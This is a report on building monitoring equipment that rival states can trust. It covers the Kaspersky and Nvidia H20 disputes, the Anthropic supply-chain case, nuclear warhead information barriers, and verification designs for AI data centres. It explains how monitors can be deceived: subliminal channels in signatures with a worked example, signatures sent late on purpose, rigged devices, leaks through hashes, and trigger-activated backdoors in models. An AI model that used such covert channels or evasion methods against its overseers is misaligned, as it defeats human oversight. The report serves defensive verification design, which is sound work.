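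None of this persuaded the US Commerce Department, which banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus and cybersecurity software in June 2024. Its Bureau of Industry and Security publicly explained the ban in its *Final Determination* (2024). The bureau can restrict technology only if a foreign country or national has an interest in it. To show that this condition was met, it cited the Swiss servers, along with the Russian company that owned the intellectual property and a Swiss subsidiary that sold licences. The move to a neutral country therefore counted as another foreign connection.

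### Why the Commerce Department rejected technical remedies

The department's main concern was jurisdiction. Kaspersky's founder and majority owner, Eugene Kaspersky, lived in Russia, and the company developed much of its software there. Russian law requires companies under its jurisdiction to cooperate with the country's intelligence services, and the company did not dispute that it would have to comply with their requests. It offered to change its US operations and staffing, but the department replied that this would do little while employees in Russia could still access the American systems.

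It also worried about customers' data. Kaspersky said that its staff in Russia could see only anonymous or aggregated data. But the company's managers could change that policy at any time, and its licence agreements allowed the software to collect device identifiers and location information. The rules for deciding which files looked suspicious could change daily, so someone could rewrite them to search customers' computers for particular documents.

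The third concern was sabotage, including sabotage by inaction. Antivirus software recognises malware using signatures, which are short descriptions of known malicious programs. Suppose Russian hackers were about to attack 50 American companies, and Kaspersky sent those companies the relevant signature a week late while sending it to other customers on time. The source code would contain nothing malicious, so a visitor to the Zurich review centre could read every line without seeing any sign of the plan. Kaspersky could also give Russian hackers a list of computers running vulnerable software, again without changing its product.

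Kaspersky complained that the department had relied on the political climate and "theoretical concerns" instead of evaluating its products properly. According to WTTL's *Commerce Adds Kaspersky to Blacklist*, the company said it had proposed letting a trusted third party verify the products' security. The complaint is partly fair, because the department objected that none of the proposed data protections would be "completely effective", a standard that hardly any security measure meets. The department's detailed response is in an appendix kept confidential because it contains business information, so outsiders cannot judge whether the department undervalued the proposals.

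But the department was right that inspecting the code could not resolve its main worry. As with the US restrictions on Huawei, it was worried about what a foreign government might order the company to do later. The same argument applies to American companies, which also have to obey their own government's orders, so Russia or China could write a similar ruling about almost any American security product.

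The ban still allowed customers to buy Kaspersky's training courses, consulting services and reports on hackers, which the department regarded as purely informational. The risk depended on the software's continuing access to customers' computers as well as on the company's nationality. This is mildly encouraging for a shared AI monitoring device, because a gateway that only hashes traffic does not need new instructions from its maker every day, and the two states could build it without any connection back to the supplier.

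### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia could do less to reassure its foreign customers, because the US government was considering requiring the kind of function they feared. The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for China after the United States banned sales of its more advanced chips there. Yicai Global's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* reports that Nvidia launched the H20 in 2023, that the US government extended the ban to it in April 2025, and that Nvidia received approval to resume sales in July.

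On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" of its H20 chip and submit supporting material, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for exported chips to include location tracking. It also said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature".

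Fortune (2025) reported Nvidia's reply that its chips had no backdoors. A few days later, Nvidia argued in a longer statement that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

The regulator's statement contained no technical evidence, such as a suspicious circuit, a piece of firmware or the result of a test on an H20. Nvidia knows how to build a tracking function and Congress wants one, but neither fact shows that the H20 contains it. China also had a commercial motive for raising doubts, since it wanted its companies to buy domestic AI chips. But Nvidia did not offer evidence that could settle the matter either. Its denial was not enough, because a compromised supplier can easily issue denials too, as Crypto AG did for years.

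In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid Nvidia's H20, especially for government work. In November Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. This policy made the backdoor question less important in practice, because those data centres would not buy the H20 even if Nvidia could prove it had no backdoor.

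### A location check seen from both sides

The tracking proposal was apparently a reference to the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in May 2025. It would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported, so that the United States could detect smuggling to China. It would also require exporters to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or were tampered with.

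A server can verify a chip's location by measuring how quickly the chip answers. The server sends a fresh random number, which the chip signs with its private key and returns. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler who has not extracted the key can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive sooner.

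This check reveals much less than a wiretap would, because it does not show what the chip is computing. It also cannot stop the chip from working. A Chinese data centre would still have reasons to object. The check needs a private key inside the chip, firmware that uses the key, and a regular connection to a server that someone else controls. Whoever can update the firmware might later change it so that the chip works only with permission. The data centre would also have to reveal where its chips are, and some of them might be at a military site.

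In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed software that could estimate a chip's location from such delays. Nvidia presented it as an optional service that data-centre owners could install to monitor their own chips, and said it could not control them remotely. This is a reasonable compromise for honest customers who want to know where their chips are, but it would do little to catch smugglers, who would not install it. A version that owners could not refuse would be much closer to what the Chinese regulator feared.

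Unlike a backdoor, a location check that American law openly requires is not hidden. But the Chinese user has not agreed to it and cannot easily confirm that it does only what the law describes. The check can therefore be both an American export control and a foreign government's foothold in the user's machine.

Nvidia could hardly satisfy both governments. If Congress made the check compulsory, Nvidia could no longer truthfully say that nobody could track its chips. Any proof it gave China that the chips had no tracking function would also show Congress that they did not meet the proposed requirement.

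If both states agreed to a location check in a treaty, examined it, and received the same information from each other's chips, neither would have grounds to call it a backdoor, even if the circuit were unchanged. But a state that had first encountered location checks in a rival's export controls would probably still have good reason to wonder whether a similar function in a treaty device also helped enforce those controls.

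### Anthropic: a domestic supplier declared a risk

The United States has applied much the same suspicion to one of its own companies, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government normally uses this label for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries.

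Until then the department had treated Anthropic as trustworthy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company had received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the government had approved Claude at the highest levels of cloud security for unclassified work. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic.

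The department wanted the military to be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, saying it did not consider the model safe for either. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The department completed its formal designation on 3 March.

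Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the security case in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

The evidence in court did not support the fear of interference during an operation. Nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to the models on the department's systems. It could not see what users typed, alter a deployed model or shut it down. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. But the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, and Anthropic does not run those tests.

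The government's remaining worry has some technical basis. Testing may miss a model that behaves badly only in response to a rare trigger, just as it may miss a hardware Trojan. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings users cannot inspect. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in that the department said it no longer trusted the company.

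### Two courts, two definitions of risk

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the designation under the first law was unlawful. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In Lin's view, a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, violating the company's right to free speech. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

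On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found sufficient grounds to treat the continued use of Claude as a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). This law also covers attempts to "manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority read that word as requiring no bad motive and said the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

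| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Conduct the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Sabotage or other manipulation of a system |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The appeals court therefore accepted that a supplier's continuing influence over its product can be a security risk even if the supplier is open about it and means no harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception, and she objected that the majority's reading covered any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the department considered unreasonable.

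Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, saying that the military faces operational uncertainty when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses. A commander who has planned around Claude needs to know whether it will do the job. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which both Anthropic and Judge Lin agreed the department could do, but a weaker reason to apply a label associated with sabotage. The label also kept other defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

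On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. The California order remained in force after the September ruling, as 杨 reported in *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, so one designation was blocked while the other stood.

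If Judge Lin was right about the retaliation, the affair is weak evidence of how much the department feared Claude. But it suggests that a clearance does little to protect a supplier once its relationship with a government breaks down. The department's vetting took 18 months, while the formal case for the designation took a few days.

The appeals court's reading could also affect AI control subsystems such as on-chip limiters. Suppose the United States agreed to let a treaty body issue a chip's licences. If motive is irrelevant, a US official could plausibly call the chip's supplier a supply-chain risk for complying with the treaty, at least where the chip ran national-security systems. Legislation implementing the treaty would need to rule this out explicitly.

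## Nuclear arms control: measuring equipment that neither side trusted

Huawei and Nvidia each struggled to convince one foreign government that their equipment had not been compromised. Since the late 1980s, nuclear weapons laboratories have been trying to build a measuring device that two rival states would both trust, which is a harder problem.

A treaty that limited nuclear warheads would require inspectors to confirm that an object in a closed container was a warhead, for example before its owner dismantled it and claimed credit for the reduction. Governments have mostly avoided such inspections. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (2018) notes that under most treaties, including New START between the United States and Russia, inspectors check delivery systems such as bombers and missiles. Inspectors can count these without learning how a warhead works, but surplus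 warheads in storage remain unchecked.

### Who holds the device last

Nuclear specialists call the prover the host and the verifier the inspector. All nuclear weapons contain radioactive material, so a detector outside the container can pick up gamma rays and neutrons. A good measurement shows the material's type, amount and arrangement, which are among the most closely guarded secrets of nuclear-armed states.

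As with the AI data-centre gateway, the host has to check the device for leaks and the inspector has to check it for false reports. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, point out that either check is fairly straightforward on its own. Doing both is harder because each party wants to be the last to examine the device in private. If the inspector had it last, they could add a transmitter, while the host could add a hidden switch that makes a fake warhead pass. The inspector may also want to take the device apart after the measurement, when the host has most reason to refuse because it may still contain secret data.

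### A device that answers yes or no

The usual solution is an information barrier, a system of hardware, software and procedures that processes the secret measurement and shows only whether the object passed. A detector records the energy of each gamma ray, and a computer compares the results with criteria the parties agreed on beforehand, then turns on a green or red light.

The criteria can be a list of attributes, such as a minimum ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. If the minimum were 10, objects with ratios of 12 and 16 would turn on the same green light, so the inspector could not tell them apart. A suitable lump of plutonium would also pass, even if it had never been part of a weapon.

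The alternative is to compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both parties accept as genuine. They might obtain such a warhead by letting the inspector pick a missile at random and watch the host remove its warhead. Comparing an object with a template takes minutes, whereas measuring attributes can take hours. But the template is secret, and someone has to store it between inspections.

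An information barrier makes the inspector's job harder because, as MacArthur and colleagues observe, it hides the evidence that would confirm the host's declaration as effectively as it hides the host's secrets.

### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on ways for the agency to check material from dismantled weapons while the material was still in a secret form. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes the device that US researchers developed for this Trilateral Initiative. It measured six attributes with a gamma-ray detector and a neutron detector. Four computers collected the data and a fifth combined them, and the computers ran versions of DOS and Windows. A successor ran on a single computer with Windows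 XP, although its barrier was a much simpler chip with custom software. An inspector would have had to check a great deal of commercial hardware and software.

The US government was also paying for a site at Mayak, in Russia, to store up to 50 tons of plutonium from weapons. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, expected that at sites like this the host would supply and operate the equipment while the inspector watched. They wanted designers to use simple parts with complete documentation and as little operating system as possible. Inspectors would recompile the software from its source code and compare it with the installed copy. The device's shielding would have to keep secrets in and remote-control signals out.

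These rules were sensible, but no device has yet satisfied both parties. Kütt and Glaser concluded that, after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated an information barrier that a host would allow near a real warhead and whose results an inspector would trust.

### Britain and Norway build one together

In 2007 Britain and Norway began jointly designing an information barrier, the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had tried this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, so the engineers could not discuss real warheads. According to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, the engineers first used cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that is not a weapon material, so they could talk freely. Hoibraten (2011), in *UK Norway Vertic Collaboration*, reports that each country built a prototype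 from the agreed design.

A later version checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper by the two governments, describes a light, battery-powered device made from standard commercial components. The team wrote its software twice, once in a high-level language and once in low-level code close to what the processor runs, to see which was easier to check. In autumn 2012 the team tried the device at Dounreay, in Scotland, on plutonium samples weighing hundreds of grams. They then improved the calculations and tested them in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples.

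The device could confirm in a laboratory that an object contained weapons-grade plutonium. The two governments still called it a research tool and had not agreed on how to interpret a green light for an unknown object at a working weapons site.

They also rehearsed inspections with two invented countries, nuclear-armed Torland and non-nuclear Luvania. Norway played Torland in 2008 and 2009, and Britain did in 2010, at its Atomic Weapons Establishment. The 2010 hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests but not volunteer help. They would not hand over building plans or explain how the containers were made. The Norwegian inspectors could not tell whether the host might fool the detector from outside, for instance through the container or the room, and they left without a workable inspection strategy. Fire and explosives rules also cut into their time.

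The two countries were allies who wanted the exercise to work, and a real rival would probably be less helpful. Even a perfectly trustworthy device would not have solved the Norwegians' problem, because they did not know enough about the place where they would use it. The initiative's more hopeful conclusion is that trust and confidence are different. Two states may trust each other very little and still be highly confident that they would notice cheating.

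### Choosing from a common pool

In the 2010 exercise, the hosts supplied and operated the equipment but let the inspectors select items at random, according to the UK government (2012). Kouzes and Fuller call random selection "perhaps the most powerful" tool for checking such equipment. MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure in six steps:

1. The two parties design the device together.
2. The host examines several identical copies and approves them all.
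3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home. The parties lock the rest away as spares under a joint seal.
4. The inspector's experts take the second copy apart.
5. The parties test the first copy together at the host's site.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

The inspector is never alone with the working copy before the measurement, so they cannot add a transmitter to it. The host does have that access, but would have to rig copies without knowing which one the inspector will dismantle.

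Suppose there are ten copies of the equipment and the inspector takes one home to dismantle. The host succeeds if the working copy is rigged and the dismantled one is clean. Its best plan is to rig five, which gives it a 28% chance of success and a 50% chance of exposure. If the inspector dismantles four, the host does best by rigging two, but its chance of success falls to 11% and its chance of exposure rises to 67%. A state that would face serious consequences if caught would probably not accept those odds.

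This calculation assumes that dismantling a rigged copy would reveal the change, which is doubtful for an alteration deep inside a modern chip. Random selection is also useless against a weakness in the shared design, since every copy would have it. And each party has to guard the right copies at the right times, which is expensive. MacArthur and colleagues admit that people often invoke random selection without understanding how it would work in practice.

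Designers of earthquake sensors for monitoring a nuclear test ban had considered similar schemes, in which one party built several sensors and the other dismantled a sample. They also required the sensor to generate its own signing key after both parties had sealed it, so that no official ever held a copy (Anderson 2020, *Nuclear Command and Control*). Otherwise, a state could disown an embarrassing message by claiming that the official who held the key had defected and forged it.

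The idea also appears in proposals for AI chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) calculate that testing one in every 1,000 finished chips would give a 63% chance of testing at least one chip from a compromised batch of 1,000.

### A valid signature can carry a secret

A device can also leak secrets through the answers it is supposed to give. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptologist at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, discovered this while studying a plan the United States was considering in 1978. According to Anderson, giant trucks would have moved 100 Minuteman missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that the Soviet Union would have to destroy every silo to be sure of hitting them all. The Soviets needed to confirm that there were no more than 100 missiles without learning which silos held them.

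Each silo would contain a Soviet sensor that reported only whether a missile was there. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) explains that the sensor would sign its report so that the Soviets could verify the signature but the Americans could not forge it. The reports would pass through a US facility, which would check that they contained nothing else. But ten extra bits would be enough to identify a silo, because ten bits can represent 1,024 numbers.

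*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the simplest way to smuggle out a single bit, using a signature method that allows two valid answers for the same message. For example, suppose the secret primes are 5 and 11, and their product, 55, is public. To sign a message, the sensor finds a number whose square leaves the message as the remainder after division by 55. Anyone can check the signature by squaring it. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, only someone who knew them could find such a number.

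Let 14 mean "missile present". The sensor can sign this with either 17 or 28, because 17² = 289 = 5 × 55 + 14 and 28² = 784 = 14 × 55 + 14. Soviet engineers could program the sensor to use 17 to send a hidden 0 and 28 to send a hidden 1. The Americans would square either number, divide by 55, get a remainder of 14, and correctly conclude that the message was only "missile present". In Moscow, the Soviets would see which number the sensor had used and so learn the hidden bit.

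The numbers 27 and 38 would be valid too, so each signature could carry two bits, enough to identify which quarter of the missile field it came from. Modern signatures can carry much more hidden information. The Digital Signature Algorithm, a US standard, uses a fresh random number for every signature. A dishonest sensor can keep trying new numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature match the silo's number, which takes about 1,024 attempts on average.

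Simmons also showed that a hidden message can be as long as the open one if the receiver knows the signing key. Most people would never share that key, because the receiver could then forge their signature. That risk would not have mattered to the Soviet Union, which would have controlled both the sensor and the receiver.

ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that all the experts had approved the plan before it reached Simmons, whose laboratory was only helping to design the hardware. The NSA reportedly accepted that his attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. A commenter who had read a longer account by Simmons wrote that the Americans had let the Soviets choose their own cipher in the hope of learning about Soviet cryptography. If that is right, this attempt to gather intelligence made the attack possible.

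Another reader doubted that the SALT II treaty, which ScienceBlogs gives as the plan's background, required any cut in Minuteman missiles, and Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the later MX. The mathematics does not depend on this history. The United States never used the plan, apparently because of its cost.

### Removing the signer's choice

Anderson's remedy is a signature method, such as RSA, that allows only one valid signature for each message. In the small example, replacing squares with cubes is enough. The only number below 55 whose cube leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 55 is 9 (9³ = 729 = 13 × 55 + 14). Because the sensor can produce only one valid signature, that signature cannot carry a hidden bit.

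Some signature methods need a random number, and *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) suggests letting the host help pick it. As with the jointly chosen constants discussed earlier, the sensor first commits to a number, here by sending it encrypted. The host then sends a random number. The sensor must multiply the two, use the product in its signature and reveal its own number so that the host can check the calculation. Because the host's number is random, the product is random too, whatever number the sensor chose.

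This closes the channel in the signatures but leaves others open. The sensor's makers could hide a little information in its public key, but only once. The sensor could also leak information by varying the timing of its messages, or send one bit by stopping in the middle of the procedure, though stopping would alert the host. An AI data-centre gateway that signs its reports would need similar precautions.

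### Processors older than the treaty

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the hardware easier to trust. In 2015 their team built an information barrier based on a modern circuit board with a Linux computer. For the next version they used an Apple IIe, an early-1980s home computer whose 6502 processor was designed in the 1970s.

Someone who rigged a 6502 at that time would have had to anticipate that treaty inspectors might one day use it to check warheads, and then hide a useful weakness that nobody found for forty years. Kütt and Glaser consider this implausible, and they are surely right if the chip really is that old. The processor is also simple, with 4,237 transistors compared with billions in modern ones. Hobbyists have photographed it, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors. Its features are almost 300 times as wide as those of the 28-nanometre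 chip in which Puschner's team missed three alterations.

The device compares each new measurement with a template. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them into 12 energy ranges. For each range, it subtracts the template's count from the new count, squares the difference and divides by the template's count. It then adds up the 12 results. If the template had 10,000 gamma rays in one range, a new count of 10,100 would add 1 to the total and a count of 11,000 would add 100. Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set the limit for passing at 100.

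In the test, a cobalt-60 source served as the "genuine" object, and adding a weak caesium-137 source made it the "fake". The device measured each 150 times and clearly told them apart. The test was fairly easy because the template was the average of 150 measurements of the genuine object, apparently the same 150 that were then compared with the template, and because neither object resembled a warhead or contained plutonium.

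The bigger weakness is that only part of the device was old. Kütt and Glaser designed two new cards for it, which a host could rig. One powers the detector and the other turns its signals into numbers. A company also still makes the 6502, so a dishonest host could put a new, altered chip in an old-looking package. Inspectors would have to confirm the chip's age or compare its circuit with the known design, and Kütt and Glaser planned to investigate both. The approach also suits only slow work. A processor running at one million cycles per second can count gamma rays, but it could not keep up with an AI data centre's traffic.

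### Is there a way to prove that electronics are clean?

The review of arms-control electronics quoted earlier found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities". Kütt and Glaser similarly write in their history that several research efforts produced prototypes, but that it proved difficult to show that these had no hidden switches or leaks. The reasons are the same as for other chips. Kouzes and Fuller point to hidden features that wait for a trigger, and Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, point to changes below the level of a transistor.

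The statement means only that no method is accepted, not that none could exist. Engineers can account for every transistor in a 6502, and a host and an inspector might agree that this is enough. Governments have also had little reason to compromise, because without a treaty that depends on checking warheads, they can reject an imperfect device and lose nothing. Kütt and Glaser argue the reverse, that lack of trust in the electronics has kept such checks out of arms control. Both explanations may be partly true.

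The statement is more convincing for complicated chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* calls proving that advanced chips are free of supply-chain attacks an unsolved problem.

### Hiding the secret before measuring it

Some physicists prefer to keep the secret out of the electronics. Their model is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reports an experiment with a neutron beam. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, so the neutrons that pass through an object show what it is made of. The host adds a filter of similar material, in an amount it keeps secret, and the detector measures only the combined effect of the object and the filter.

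Suppose a reference warhead contains 4 kilograms of plutonium and the filter contains 1.5. The inspector learns that the total is 5.5 kilograms, so the warhead contains no more than 5.5. If a second object gives the same result with the same filter from several angles, it matches the reference. Because the reading reveals so little, the inspector could in principle bring a detector that the host had never touched.

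The inspector would still need to know that the reference warhead was genuine and that nobody had changed the filter between measurements. If the second object held only 3 kilograms, the host could make it appear to match by secretly switching to a 2.5-kilogram filter. Guarding a metal filter for an afternoon is much easier than proving that a computer has no backdoor.

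## Designs for monitoring AI data centres without a trusted supplier

Nuclear laboratories have tried both to build electronics that rival states could trust and to keep secrets out of the electronics. Researchers working on AI data centres are similarly split. Some want to build monitoring equipment so open and so well protected that every party could trust it. Others want each state to rely only on its own computers while watching everything the other state's computers send out.

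### FlexHEG: a second chip beside every AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could record what the AI chip did and sign statements about it.

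Suppose states agreed to limit the number of calculations anyone may use to train a model. The guarantee processors in a data centre would combine their records and sign one statement that the training stayed below the limit. The verifier could check the signature without learning the exact number of calculations or anything else about the model.

If sensors detected someone breaking into the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including the private key used to make these signatures. It could also blow tiny fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. The tamper system would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

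FlexHEG could also enforce rules. The guarantee processor could block a prohibited job, or stop the AI chip unless its owner installed a new signed update about every three months. The states would agree in advance whose signatures an update needed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a much milder version, which only issues signed certificates that the owner can show to others or keep private.

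Petrie and colleagues expect the physical security and the verification software to take several years. But Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Early versions could also use parts that companies already have commercial reasons to develop. For example, a custom network card could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras.

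### Re-running work in a jointly verified data centre

The verifier could also repeat samples of the prover's work in a separate facility. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose combining such a facility, which they call a mutually verified data centre, with narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres. They think this could work within a few years if states made a serious effort.

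While training a model, a company regularly saves copies of it, called checkpoints. The verifier would choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random, and the facility would repeat the training between them. If the prover described the training truthfully, the result should closely match the second checkpoint. For a model already serving customers, the facility would instead regenerate randomly chosen answers.

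The facility has to handle the model and its training data without revealing them. Baker and colleagues would divide responsibility between the two parties. The verifier would supply, guard and operate the computers, so it could trust their results. The prover would control the room around them, block radio signals, supervise the operators, stop anyone leaving with a storage device and limit the information sent out. This arrangement requires less of the chips, but the prover still has to believe that nothing can leak from a room full of its rival's computers. Scher and Thiergart called infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

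The verifier might also need the same type of AI chip as the prover, because different chips can give slightly different results. If the prover's country designed that chip, the chip could contain a backdoor that makes false results look correct. Baker and colleagues suggest also having the prover adapt its software to run on the verifier's own hardware, and comparing the two sets of results.

### Why shared equipment is hard to trust

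Aarne and Petrie cite Dual EC as a warning that a published design can still contain a subtle backdoor. They suggest that experts from rival states develop the FlexHEG design together and justify every choice, which would make it awkward for anyone to insist on an unexplained constant, as the NSA did with Dual EC. They expect outside review to work better for the guarantee processor than for the enclosure, because engineers can prove some properties of circuits and programs mathematically but have no comparable method for physical defences.

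If the states could not agree on one processor, each bloc could make its own, and both would go in the same enclosure. The AI chip would run only while the two processors gave the same output, so a backdoor in one would not be enough to fake a result. Aarne and Petrie think buyers could accept the extra cost if, for example, it raised the price of the protection from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price. However, either bloc could stop the other's AI chips by making its own processor disagree. Both blocs would also have to trust the enclosure that protects the comparison, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures made by different blocs.

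Baker and colleagues see a danger in a designer's authority to sign updates, and that danger applies here too. FlexHEG could reduce it by requiring signatures from several states. But if every state had to sign and chips stopped working without regular updates, one state could eventually shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie consider keeping the existing rules in force for longer during such a dispute.

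An understated performance figure could hide computing power. If a manufacturer states that a chip can do 800 trillion calculations per second when it can do 1,000 trillion, the prover could account for all of the declared capacity and still have a fifth of the real capacity left for secret work. In a data centre with 100,000 of these chips, that is equivalent to 20,000 chips. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier could estimate the true speed by comparing the chip with known ones, but a precise figure would require scanning the chip's circuits.

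Scanning is slow, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues propose stripping many copies at once, each down to a different layer. If each layer took a day, 100 chips and 100 sets of equipment would reduce the work from 100 days to one. This is a good way to look for a flaw that every copy shares. But if a saboteur altered one layer in only one of the 100 copies, the inspectors would have a 1% chance of looking at that layer in that copy.

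Mistakes in security features built into AI chips would also be expensive to correct. A software update usually can't repair a flaw in a chip's circuits, so a state that relied on these features might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

### Following one request through Cankaya's design

Cankaya recommends that researchers give much less priority to building processors that two rival states could both trust. In this alternative design, each state uses its own processors, and optical fibres carry copies of their output to the other state. Suppose a customer asks an AI model to summarise a document:

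1. The request arrives at the data centre, where the prover's equipment decrypts it. An optical splitter copies the signal, so that one copy continues to the AI servers and another goes to the verifier's hashing device.
2. The device hashes the traffic in groups of packets. It does not know which packets belong to the customer's request.
3. The hashes pass through a relay that the prover controls. The relay converts the light into an electrical signal and back into light, and it changes the timing. This removes any message hidden in the light or the timing.
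4. Splitters copy the relay's output to both parties. The verifier's device checks that the relay has not changed the hashes. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that the device sent nothing else.
5. The model's answer goes back to the customer over the same monitored link. The prover stores the traffic, along with a list of which hashes belong to which request.

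The prover's check in the fourth step catches a dishonest device only after the hashes have left. A 256-bit hash is long enough to carry an encryption key, so a single false hash could leak one. The relay could hold each hash until the prover has checked it. Cankaya does not require this, but the added protection seems worth a short delay.

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed for this kind of monitoring also removes hidden messages from the traffic itself. Network packets contain fields that the sender can fill in fairly freely, and the gateway overwrites them with random numbers. The prover and verifier generate these numbers jointly, as with the constants discussed earlier, so that neither can choose them alone. Each commits to a number, and the gateway compares the two digit by digit, writing a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. If the prover chose 0110 and the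 verifier chose 1010, the result would be 1100.

Weeks later, the verifier might pick the customer's request for an audit. The audit runs inside the prover's data centre on at least three isolated computers, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The verifier sends the chosen hash in through a one-way link. The prover then supplies the matching traffic and everything needed to repeat the work, including the exact model, the software versions and the number of requests the chip was processing at once.

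Each computer first checks that the traffic matches the hash. It then reruns the request and checks that it gets the same answer. Finally, it checks whether the work followed the rules, for example by using an approved model. The three computers compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. If they find no violation, the result can be just the list of hashes the verifier asked about.

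A computer simple enough to secure would be too slow to run a large model, so Cankaya would have it send the work to an ordinary AI chip that nobody has to trust. The simple computer would give the chip the customer's request but not the answer that the prover claims the model gave, then compare the two answers itself. A corrupted chip could still return a wrong answer, but it would have no information about which wrong answer matched the prover's claim.

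### Why both states have to inspect only simple parts

Each processor in this design serves one party, and the other party can check what the processor sends. The verifier has no reason to build itself a hashing device that produces false hashes, and the prover can see every hash. The same reasoning applies to the prover's relay, because the verifier's device receives what the relay sends on.

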